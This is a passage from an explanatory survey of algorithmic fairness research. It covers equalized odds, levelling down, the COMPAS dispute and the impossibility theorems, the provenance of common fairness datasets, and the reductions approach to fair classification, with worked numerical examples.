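If d is 0.05 and the loss from a mistake is at most 1, the correction adds at most about 0.14 to the average loss. This guarantee is rather loose, and an analyst who doesn't know R<sub>best</sub> can't compute d.

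The guarantee also gives little assurance about correcting a classifier that has already reduced its information to yes or no. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up that Srebro co-wrote, gives an example in which post-processing fails badly. Half the people have a positive outcome. A person's group matches the outcome 90% of the time, and the only other feature, X, matches it 80% of the time. (The paper uses a general parameter, ε, which is 0.1 here.) A classifier that minimises errors and ignores fairness will predict from the group alone and be wrong for 10% of people. Its prediction is then identical to the group, so post-processing has no other information to use and can do no better than a coin flip, with 50% errors. Predicting from X instead would satisfy equalized odds with only 20% errors.

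This is consistent with the earlier theorem, since the optimal score still contains the information in X. In the group A = 1, the score is about 0.97 for people with X = 1 and 0.69 for people with X = 0. In the group A = 0, it is about 0.31 and 0.03. A threshold of 0.8 in the first group and 0.1 in the second accepts exactly the people with X = 1. The classifier lost this information when it turned the score into a yes or a no. Woodworth and colleagues showed that a score can also lose this information if the designers restrict the model to few features, as they often must when data is limited.

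Their remedy has two steps. They use half the data to find the most accurate classifier whose true and false positive rates differ between groups by less than a small tolerance, and the other half to post-process that classifier. Post-processing helps because the first step alone can leave discrimination that grows with the complexity of the set of possible classifiers. Both steps need data on enough people from even the rarest combination of group and outcome.

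The first step is too slow for almost any interesting set of classifiers. Woodworth and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, that even an approximate version of the problem for linear predictors can take exponential time. They therefore proposed a weaker criterion that constrains only the covariances between score, group and outcome. Under that criterion, an analyst can find the best linear predictor and then correct it with no loss. So the value of post-processing depends on the criterion and on how much information the original predictor keeps.

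### The levelling-down objection

In the worked example, equalized odds does not help the group that the classifier works badly for. The counts below come from the same two groups of 200 people. Equality of opportunity has two rows because true positive rates of 0.6 and 0.8 give the same total number of errors.

| Rule | Errors in A = 0 | Errors in A = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 40 | 70 | 110 |
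| Equalized odds | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Equality of opportunity, rate 0.6 | 55 | 70 | 125 |
| Equality of opportunity, rate 0.8 | 40 | 85 | 125 |

Philosophers use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-off worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this is common in fair machine learning. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can reclassify some Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk. The system then misses more cancers among white patients without catching any more among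 Black patients.

Designers end up doing this because they require equal rates and then maximize accuracy. Accuracy falls least when the changes are made to the cases the classifier is least sure about, which occur in both groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both reached parity partly by reducing the better-off group's rates. Reports on such methods often give only the gap between groups, which hides this reduction.

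The worked example suggests that the objection is stronger against equalized odds than against equality of opportunity. Under equality of opportunity, the lender could lower the true positive rate for A = 0 to 0.6, or raise the rate for A = 1 to 0.8 by also accepting half of that group's predicted negatives. If both kinds of error cost the same, the two options tie. If refusing a good applicant costs even slightly more than accepting a bad one, the lender does better to raise the rate for A = 1. Under equalized odds, the lender cannot raise A = 1 to the original rates for A = 0, because those rates lie outside the quadrilateral for A = 1. In cancer screening, where missing a case is much worse than a false alarm, a loss function that reflects this can prevent some of the levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose the more direct solution of setting a minimum acceptable rate for every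 group and dropping the requirement of equality.

Hardt and colleagues partly answered this in the 2016 paper by arguing that their criteria move the burden of uncertainty from the badly predicted group to the decision maker, who can respond by collecting better data. If better data made the classifier as accurate for A = 1 as for A = 0, the lender would make 30 fewer errors without a fairness constraint and 60 fewer under equalized odds, since it could also go back to the original predictions for A = 0. The relative difference is larger for small groups. If A = 1 had only 20 people, the same improvement would prevent three errors without the constraint and 33 with it.

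The strength of this argument depends on whom the mistakes harm. Until the lender improves the classifier, 20 more creditworthy people in the group A = 0 are denied loans, and an undetected cancer harms the patient far more than the hospital. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own advice to apply post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option, because an incentive to improve the classifier won't help anyone if the lender can't improve it.

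### The credit-score study

To see what trade-offs the definitions would involve in practice, Hardt and colleagues applied them to American credit scores from 2003, with race (Asian, white, Hispanic or black) as the protected attribute. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months as having defaulted.

The data came from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which used the credit records of 301,536 people from the credit bureau TransUnion. The paper calls the scores FICO scores, after the best-known brand, but they were TransUnion's own TransRisk scores. About a fifth of the people had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. The Federal Reserve took race from applications for Social Security cards. Before 1981 the form offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", so staff used a statistical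 model to estimate which of the earlier applicants would have chosen Asian or Hispanic, which makes the results for those two groups less certain.

The paper assumes a lender for whom a loan to someone who defaults costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would repay. Such a lender makes money on people with less than an 18% chance of defaulting. The 18% is the share of people with a credit score of 620, a common cut-off for loans on the best terms, who defaulted on some account. Hardt and colleagues then found the most profitable thresholds under each of five policies.

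| Policy | Requirement | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | None; each group has its own most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same share of non-defaulters and the same share of defaulters qualify in every group | 80.2% |
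| Demographic parity | The same share of every group qualifies | 69.8% |

Equality of opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of the maximum profit, compared with 30.2% for parity. Equalized odds costs much more than equality of opportunity because the scores were most accurate for white people, and the lender has to give up that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also levelled down non-defaulters' access to loans, because it made lending more cautious and loans slightly harder for them to get in every group.

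The race-blind policy earns almost as much as the maximum-profit policy, but it does little for fairness. Under both policies, black non-defaulters were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian non-defaulters, while under parity they were more likely to qualify. The Federal Reserve found that scores predicted default within every group, but that black borrowers on average defaulted more often than others with similar scores, and Asian borrowers less often. A lender that maximised profit separately for each group would therefore probably require higher scores from black applicants than a race-blind lender would.

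These figures illustrate the method and are not estimates of what a bank would lose. The study counts default on any account. At the same cut-off, the chance of default on a particular new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it shows the difference between their two definitions more clearly. The ranking of the policies can also change with the data. In the invented data that Wattenberg and colleagues use, both groups are equally likely to repay, and equality of opportunity is slightly less profitable than parity. Parity is expensive mainly when repayment rates differ between groups.

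American lenders would also have trouble adopting these policies. The Federal Reserve noted that the law bars the use of race in credit-scoring models and generally forbids lenders from collecting it on non-mortgage credit applications. Four of the five policies use a separate threshold for each race. The fifth, which applies the same threshold to every race, fails both of the paper's definitions.

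### What the statistics can't distinguish

An analyst needs only the joint statistics of the outcome, the group and the prediction to check equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious, because they don't depend on what the features mean or how they relate to each other. Demographic parity and calibration are also oblivious. Oblivious criteria are convenient when a company keeps its scoring model secret, but they make some very different situations look identical.

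The paper constructs two such scenarios, in which A and Y take the values 1 and −1. In both, about 88% of the group with A = 1 repay, compared with about 12% of the other group.

In one situation, the lender knows each applicant's group, perhaps from the language spoken at home, and a measure of past financial behaviour, X<sub>2</sub>, that is related to the group only through the outcome. The most accurate score adds the two:

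R<sub>best</sub> = A + X<sub>2</sub>

This looks like racial profiling, because the lender lowers people's scores because of their group. The best score that satisfies equalized odds is X<sub>2</sub> alone, which seems clearly fairer.

In the other situation, repayment depends only on income, X<sub>3</sub>, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is just the income. It violates equalized odds, and to fix this the lender has to subtract the group:

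R<sub>odds</sub> = X<sub>3</sub> − A

Two people with an income of 1, one from each group, are equally likely to repay, but the corrected score is 0 for the person from the group A = 1 and 2 for the person from the other group. Some people would call this correction justified affirmative action and others would call it discrimination, but it does not remove profiling.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that the outcome, the group and both scores have identical joint statistics in the two situations. A test that uses only those statistics must therefore give the same result for the most accurate score in both situations, even though many people would object to that score in one and accept it in the other. Access to the features doesn't help by itself, because the data are consistent with either causal account. An analyst needs outside knowledge, for example that income directly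 affects repayment. The causal papers at NIPS 2017 tried to use such knowledge.

The proceedings version of the paper mentions this result in one sentence and refers readers to the longer manuscript. There, Hardt and colleagues warn that their test can't prove that a predictor is fair or unfair. They recommend using it to find problems that deserve closer investigation.

### Whether the outcome itself is fair

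Both definitions treat the recorded outcome, Y, as the truth. Suppose a company wants to predict which employees will perform well and uses managers' ratings as Y. Among 100 men and 100 women, half of each group are good at the job. The managers recognise all 50 of the good men but only 30 of the good women. A classifier that reproduces the ratings perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it identifies only 60% of the women who are actually good at the job, compared with 100% of the men.

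Hardt and colleagues acknowledged that outcome data could be unreliable or biased and asked users to examine how they define and collect it. Their method can't detect these flaws, and post-processing to match biased labels could make matters worse. Biased outcome data isn't rare. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe hospital systems that used the cost of a patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Because minority patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the systems underestimated how much care they needed.

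The outcome is often missing for some people, such as applicants a lender refuses, so the lender can't calculate either of the rates it is supposed to equalise. The credit-score study avoids part of this problem by counting defaults on any account, including those with other lenders. But it leaves out people who had no score, and according to the Federal Reserve, black people and young people were less likely than others to have one.

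## What did COMPAS, Adult income and other shared datasets contribute?

The three fairness papers at NIPS 2016 had no dataset in common. In 2017, at least four of the nine fairness papers at NIPS ran experiments on Adult, a table of American survey data. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists three of these papers as using Adult, and a fourth is *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017).

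In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) searched seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops for articles with words like "fair" or "bias" in their titles. They found 558 relevant articles from 2014 to June 2021, which together used 226 datasets. More than 100 of the datasets appeared only once, while the three most popular appeared repeatedly.

| Dataset | Records | Outcome to predict | Usual protected attributes | Articles using it |
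|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | About 49,000 | Income above $50,000 | Sex, race | 118 |
| COMPAS | 7,214 | New arrest within two years | Race, sex | 81 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Whether the borrower paid every instalment on time | Sex, age | 35 |

### How ProPublica built the COMPAS data

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. In May 2016, ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants and published the data behind the story.

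ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains where the data came from. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, so the reporters kept only the 11,757 people scored at that stage. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, up to 1 April 2016, and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found wrong matches in just under 4%.

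The reporters counted someone as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated any score above 4, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend, because the tool's guide for practitioners describes these as the scores that interest supervision agencies. After removing people with too short a follow-up, they had 7,214 left, most of them black or white.

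| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher scores that proved right | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants in the COMPAS data who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low score.

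### Why Northpointe could disagree

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS and was later renamed Equivant, analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion. It argued in *Response to ProPublica* that the scores were equally predictive for both races. Among defendants with higher scores, roughly the same share of each race went on to reoffend, as the last row of the table shows. Statisticians call this predictive parity.

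ProPublica replied that it had found the same thing, with about 60% of higher-risk predictions correct for both races, and that its complaint was about who was affected by the 40% that were wrong. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica conceded one small error, which affected four of the 10,985 people in a separate analysis of violent crime and did not change the result.

ProPublica and Northpointe both had their numbers right, but they divided the same false positives by different totals. COMPAS wrongly marked 805 black defendants and 349 white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe divided each count by the number of defendants of that race with higher scores, which gives 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants. ProPublica divided each count by the number of defendants of that race who did not reoffend, which gives 45% and 23%.

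Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the equation that connects the two measures. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of positive predictions that prove correct, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If PPV is the same in two groups and the base rates differ, then FPR and FNR can't both be the same.

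Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Because 60% of the people it flags reoffend, it must also flag 200 of the 500 who do not, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of about 0.17. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure, but by ProPublica's, people in the first group who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged.

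In Broward County the base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any tool with predictive parity would have had some imbalance in its error rates. Chouldechova calls the gap that ProPublica found a direct consequence of this, which is a little too strong. The false positive rate for black defendants was 1.9 times the rate for white defendants, and the difference in base rates alone would produce a ratio of about 1.6. Most of the remainder is because COMPAS caught 72% of black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

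A designer could equalise both the false positive rates and PPV, but at these base rates the tool would then have to flag black reoffenders only about 61% as often as white ones. Under the equation, some rates must differ, but the designer can choose which ones and by how much. Critics also objected that ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at a cut-off of 7 as well.

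The error rate that matters most depends on how a court uses the scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone above the cut-off and a shorter one to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups equals the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. If the two sentences differ by a year, ProPublica's rates imply that black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who would not. If a high score leads to extra support instead of punishment, a false negative may be the more harmful mistake.

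### The impossibility theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation covers yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: scores match actual frequencies in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in both groups.
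- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal false positive and false negative rates to scores. In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica criticized the tool for violating balance, and its defenders replied that it was calibrated.

The theorem states that a score can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates. The core of the proof is short. In a group with base rate p, let x be the average score of people with a negative outcome and y the average score of people with a positive one. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

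(1 − p) x + p y = p

which is the same as

x = p/(1−p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires both groups to have the same x and y. But if their base rates differ, p/(1−p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only when y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone with a positive outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can almost meet all three conditions only if it is almost perfect or the base rates are almost equal. A small difference in base rates therefore need not lead to a large violation of the conditions. If the second group in the earlier example had a base rate of 0.48 instead of 0.3, its false positive rate would be 0.37, close to the other group's 0.40.

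The theorem applies to any risk scores, whether they come from software or a judge's intuition. Kleinberg and colleagues chose not to recommend which condition to give up.

### Can a designer keep calibration and equalise one error rate?

Kleinberg and Raghavan, who had helped prove the theorem, worked with Pleiss and colleagues on a NIPS 2017 paper about whether a less demanding combination was possible. A designer might insist on calibration, because uncalibrated scores would give judges a reason to consider race when interpreting them, and then try to equalise only the type of error that matters most. Pleiss and colleagues proved that this is sometimes possible, but that the best way to do it is unattractive.

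They measured the false positive rate of a score as the average score among people with a negative outcome. If one group has a higher rate and nobody can improve its predictions, the designer has to make the other group's predictions worse. The method picks a random share α of the better-served group and replaces each of those people's scores with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because the base rate is correct on average for a random sample. The share needed is:

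α = (e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>) / (b − e<sub>2</sub>)

where e<sub>1</sub> is the error rate in the worse-served group, e<sub>2</sub> the error rate in the better-served group, and b the error rate that the better-served group would have if everyone in it got the base rate as a score.

For example, suppose the base rates are 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, and people who do not reoffend have average scores of 0.25 and 0.15, respectively. For a false positive rate, b is the second group's base rate, 0.3. The designer then needs α = 0.10/0.15, so two thirds of the second group lose their individual scores. The change also widens the gap in false negative rates. The average score of reoffenders stays at 0.75 in the first group but falls from 0.65 to about 0.42 in the second.

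Discarding information about people in the second group helps nobody in the first, so it is levelling down. It is also arbitrary, since chance decides whose information the designer discards. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method would make fewer errors unless someone finds better predictions for the first group. A designer who wants to equalise two kinds of error rate across the groups while keeping calibration needs a perfect predictor.

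They tried the method on three datasets. On Adult, they could equalise false negative rates between women and men, but the gap in false positive rates grew. On medical records of 906 people, they compared middle-aged and older patients and weighted a missed heart condition three times as heavily as a false alarm. The two groups' weighted error rates were already almost equal, so the method had little to change.

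On COMPAS, the method could not equalise false positive rates. If a score is calibrated, the average score of white defendants who do not reoffend can't exceed the reoffending rate among all white defendants, and the average for black defendants who do not reoffend was already higher than that. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that designers will often do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened version of both, and that COMPAS would benefit most from better data or more informative features.

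### Where Adult and German Credit came from

The Adult dataset is older than fairness research in computer science. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted it from the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey of March 1994 and gave it to a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, in 1996 as a general test for learning algorithms. Each row describes one person, with attributes such as age, education, occupation, race and sex, and the task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. By 2009, researchers including Calders and colleagues were using it to study discrimination.

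The survey behind Adult was good. Fabris and colleagues note that the Census Bureau designed its sample to represent the US population, that trained interviewers collected the answers, and that people reported their own race and sex. Adult's weaknesses come mostly from the extract and the task. About 7% of rows have missing values, and people tend to under-report their income in such surveys. More fundamentally, hardly anyone needs to predict from a person's job and education whether their income exceeds a fixed threshold, since a lender, for example, would simply ask them.

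German Credit records loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Its prediction task is closer to a real decision than Adult's, but the data cover only people who received a loan. The dataset also has a higher share of bad loans than the bank did, to balance the two classes.

Fabris and colleagues attribute the popularity of the three datasets to their use in early or influential work, including Pedreschi and colleagues' 2008 paper and ProPublica's investigation. With each new paper that used the same data, later researchers had more reason to use it too. The datasets also have the properties a fairness experiment needs, since they record real people, include protected attributes, and have base rates that differ between groups.

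### What later audits found

Most of the close inspection came after the datasets had become standard. *Retiring Adult* (Ding and colleagues, 2021) examined Adult's $50,000 income threshold and, according to Fabris and colleagues, found that measured accuracy and fairness both depend heavily on where the threshold is set. A method that looks fair at $50,000 might therefore look unfair at another, equally reasonable threshold. Ding and colleagues released newer datasets to replace Adult.

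German Credit has a more basic problem: many fairness papers use sex as its protected attribute, but nobody can recover sex from the data. A single column combines sex with marital status, and one of its codes covers women who are married, separated or divorced as well as single men. The original documentation wrongly assigned each code to one sex. It also reversed the labels for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the German bank's borrowers appeared to be German. Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues found papers that still extracted sex from the column two years later. Any gap those papers report between men and women therefore involves at least one group that includes people of both sexes.

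The COMPAS dataset makes reoffending look more common than it was. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it should have dropped everyone scored after 1 April 2014, but *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica dropped only those who had not reoffended.

This mistake does not undermine ProPublica's most famous figures. A false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica selected those correctly. But the extra reoffenders inflate the base rates and the share of positive predictions that proved right, so the 60% that both sides agreed on was too high. They also distort any model trained on the data.

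Other objections to COMPAS concern its outcome variable, which records new arrests, because many crimes never lead to an arrest. If police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct, then part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing. The impossibility results would still hold for arrests, but the conflict between fairness criteria could be smaller for actual crimes, and nobody has the data to check. Criminal history has the same flaw, since it consists of earlier arrests and charges.

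Bao and colleagues collected such problems in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) and advised researchers not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS. They worried that people would read a technical result as a finding about criminal justice. They suggested well-designed simulations instead, in which the researcher knows the true outcomes.

Bao and colleagues' advice was hard to follow for anyone who wanted to compare results with earlier work. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) sets out their objections and accepts them, but still reports results on COMPAS because its method improves on an earlier one that used the same data. It labels these results as a technical comparison only. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) still describes COMPAS as one of the three most common fairness datasets, though it cites earlier work for this rather than making a new count.

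### Cheap comparison and its price

Shared datasets made fairness papers easier to write and judge. A researcher with a new method could download Adult in a minute and compare the method's accuracy and remaining gap between groups with those of older methods. A reviewer could see whether the numbers had improved without knowing anything about courts or banks. Most other machine learning papers offered the same kind of evidence. Shared datasets also let researchers without access to bank or court records take part, which matters because the field's most important data is often private.

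Fabris and colleagues see a more modest benefit in the recent use of these datasets. It shows reviewers that researchers know the field's usual practices and did not invent data to suit their method.

The shared datasets probably didn't get fairness research into the main track initially. The three 2016 papers were accepted without a common benchmark, and Hardt and colleagues used credit scores to illustrate their definitions, not to compete with other methods. Shared data more plausibly helped the papers that came next, which proposed new ways to meet existing criteria. COMPAS was also the subject of a public dispute over two sensible but conflicting measures of fairness, which is unusual for a benchmark. That dispute led to theorems that hold regardless of flaws in the data.

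Relying on shared datasets made experiments less realistic and perhaps made comparisons less accurate. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* points out that most experiments on fair classification compare a few individual models, chosen with a handful of random seeds. On the common datasets, models trained in the same way can have radically different error rates for each group. When the researchers combined many models into one predictor, the gap in false positive rates on COMPAS shrank to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, and accuracy matched the best in earlier work.

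A gap that small does not contradict Chouldechova's equation, because groups with unequal base rates must still differ in PPV or in false negative rates. It does suggest that some published methods were correcting unfairness that arose by chance in a single training run. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports that unfairness was difficult to reproduce at all once the models were combined.

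## How did the ICML 2018 papers turn fairness criteria into learning algorithms?

Hardt and colleagues' 2016 method corrects a classifier after training. Building equalized odds (equal true and false positive rates across groups) into training looked much harder, because Woodworth and colleagues had shown in 2017 that it can take exponential time even for linear predictors. Three papers at ICML 2018 dealt with this kind of difficulty by assuming that ordinary learning algorithms work well in practice. They showed how to meet a fairness criterion by running such an algorithm many times on altered data.

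### Fair classification as a series of ordinary problems

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, wanted a method that would work with any type of classifier and with most definitions of fairness. They wrote the problem as:

minimise err(Q) subject to M μ(Q) ≤ c

Q is a randomised classifier, which uses one of several ordinary classifiers, chosen at random for each person. err(Q) is its error rate, and μ(Q) is a list of averages, such as the approval rate in each group. The matrix M and the vector c express the fairness criterion as inequalities between these averages. Demographic parity for two groups takes four inequalities, because each group's approval rate must equal the overall rate and each equality is written as two inequalities. Equalized odds takes eight, because the rates must match separately among people with positive outcomes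 and people with negative outcomes. A designer who can accept a small gap puts small positive numbers in c instead of zeros.

Each average must be taken over people the analyst can identify without knowing the prediction. This rules out calibration, which is defined over people who received a particular score.

The next step is to replace the constraints with penalties. The Lagrangian adds to the error rate a price λ<sub>k</sub> for each unit by which the classifier violates constraint k:

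L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ<sub>k</sub> λ<sub>k</sub> × (violation of constraint k)

Agarwal and colleagues treat fair classification as a game between a learner and an opponent. The learner chooses a randomized classifier Q to minimize L, which is the classifier's error plus a weighted sum of its fairness violations. The opponent chooses the weights to maximize L, and the weights can sum to at most B. If Q violates a constraint, the opponent can put all the weight on it, so when B is large enough, the learner gets a lower L by satisfying the constraints. At equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing its choice, Q is close to the most accurate fair classifier.

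The algorithm finds the equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly. The opponent keeps a running total θ<sub>k</sub> of past violations of each constraint, multiplied by a step size η, and sets the prices to:

λ<sub>k</sub> = B exp(θ<sub>k</sub>) / (1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(θ<sub>j</sub>))

The learner then finds the single best classifier for those penalties. The algorithm stops when the average play of both sides is close enough to an equilibrium, and returns a mixture that gives each round's classifier equal probability.

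The learner's step is an ordinary learning problem because L is an average over people, so the prices only change what each decision about a person costs. For demographic parity, the costs for person i in group a are:

cost of refusing = 1 if i would repay, 0 otherwise

cost of approving = (1 if i would default, 0 otherwise) + λ<sub>a</sub>/p<sub>a</sub> − Σ<sub>b</sub> λ<sub>b</sub>

where p<sub>a</sub> is the group's share of the data and the sum runs over all groups. λ<sub>a</sub> is the price on the group's approval rate being too high minus the price on its being too low.

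### One round with numbers

Suppose the lender from the beginning has 100 applicants in each group. In group A = 0, 50 people have a score of 0.8 and 50 have a score of 0.2. In group A = 1, 20 have a score of 0.8 and 80 have a score of 0.2. The learner may use both the score and the group.

In the first round all penalties are equal and cancel out, so the learner approves everyone with a score of 0.8. It makes 40 errors and approves 50% of group A = 0 and 20% of group A = 1, each 15 points from the overall rate of 35%. With B = 3 and η = 2, the net penalties for the next round are about 0.35 for A = 0 and −0.35 for A = 1. Each group is half the data, so the loss from approving someone rises by 0.7 in A = 0 and falls by 0.7 in A = 1.

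| Applicant | Cost of refusing | Cost of approving | Cheaper decision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, would repay | 1 | 0.7 | Approve | 0.3 |
| A = 0, would default | 0 | 1.7 | Refuse | 1.7 |
| A = 1, would repay | 1 | −0.7 | Approve | 1.7 |
| A = 1, would default | 0 | 0.3 | Refuse | 0.3 |

The learner labels each person with the decision that has the lower penalty, uses the difference between the two penalties as that person's weight, and passes the data to any algorithm that accepts weighted examples. That algorithm needs no built-in fairness constraints.

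In group A = 0, 40 of the 50 people with high scores would repay. Refusing all 50 gives a weighted error of 40 × 0.3 = 12, and approving them gives 10 × 1.7 = 17, so the learner refuses them. In group A = 1, 16 of the 80 people with low scores would repay. Approving all 80 gives 64 × 0.3 = 19.2 and refusing them gives 16 × 1.7 = 27.2, so the learner approves them. The new classifier therefore refuses everyone in A = 0 and approves everyone in A = 1.

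This overshoots, and the penalties reverse in the following round. With much smaller steps, the average settles near a mixture that uses the original rule 10 times out of 13 and the extreme rule the other 3. The lender then approves about 38% of each group and can expect 58 errors instead of 40. No other rule based on the score and the group satisfies parity with fewer errors, though some do equally well. For example, the lender could keep its original decisions and approve 30 more people in A = 1.

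A drawback of the method is that its decisions depend partly on chance. In the example, a creditworthy person in A = 0 with a high score has a 3 in 13 chance of being refused, because the method sometimes applies a rule that refuses their whole group. Real data have more features, which should make the component classifiers less extreme, but the element of chance remains. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a grid search, which tries many fixed penalties for violating the fairness constraint and lets the designer choose one of the resulting classifiers. For the lender, no penalty gives a single classifier with equal rates, because the learner switches directly from the original rule to the one that refuses the whole group. Grid search also becomes too slow as the number of groups grows. With four groups, it has to search three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized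 odds.

### The guarantee and the tests

If the learner solves every round's problem exactly, the algorithm gets within ν of an equilibrium after at most this many rounds:

4 ρ² B² ln(K + 1) / ν²

where K is the number of inequalities and ρ is the largest violation that any classifier can cause. Adding constraints costs little, since K appears only inside a logarithm. The error rate of the result is at most 2ν above that of the best fair classifier, plus a sampling error. The constraints hold up to (1 + 2ν)/B, plus a sampling error that depends on how many people from each group are in the data. For most types of classifier, this part of the guarantee is about ten times looser for a group of 100 than for a group of 10,000.

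The bound is very pessimistic. B has to be around 100 to guarantee parity between two groups to within about one percentage point, before sampling error. With ν = 0.01, the bound is then about 2.6 billion rounds. The guarantee also depends on solving the learner's problem exactly, which is intractable in the worst case for many types of classifier. The reduction therefore moves the difficulty that Woodworth and colleagues found into a step for which people already have good practical tools.

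Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, a Dutch census and the records of law students who later took the bar exam, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees. They compared it with post-processing and, for demographic parity, with Kamiran and Calders's methods of relabelling or reweighting the training data. Their method matched or beat the others, within statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often lost more accuracy than necessary for the fairness it achieved, and reweighting often left large gaps between groups. Post-processing removed the gaps but sometimes made more errors. On most of the data, nearly every method could reduce the gaps substantially with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census, which had the largest relative increase in errors.

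A practical advantage over post-processing is that the finished classifier doesn't need a person's group as an input. Training still requires group labels, so lenders who aren't allowed to collect them can't use the method.

### A classifier that is fair to every group except the combined ones

Agarwal and three of his co-authors presented an early version of their method at FAT/ML in 2017, and other researchers soon extended it to a harder problem. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, pointed out that a classifier can treat races equally and sexes equally while treating some combinations of the two very badly. Their example accepts only black men and white women. If all four combinations are equally common, the acceptance rates are:

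| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Testing for differences by race or sex alone finds none, yet the rate for every group defined by both is 50 points away from the overall rate. If the true outcome is unrelated to race and sex, comparing false positive rates by one attribute at a time also misses the problem.

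Checking the combinations one by one becomes slow when there are many attributes, since 20 yes-or-no attributes give over a million combinations. A designer also can't demand equal rates for every conceivable set of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes, such as a combination of attributes or a weighted sum above some threshold. A classifier satisfies subgroup fairness for false positive rates if, for every such group g:

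P(g, Y = 0) × |FPR − FPR<sub>g</sub>| ≤ γ

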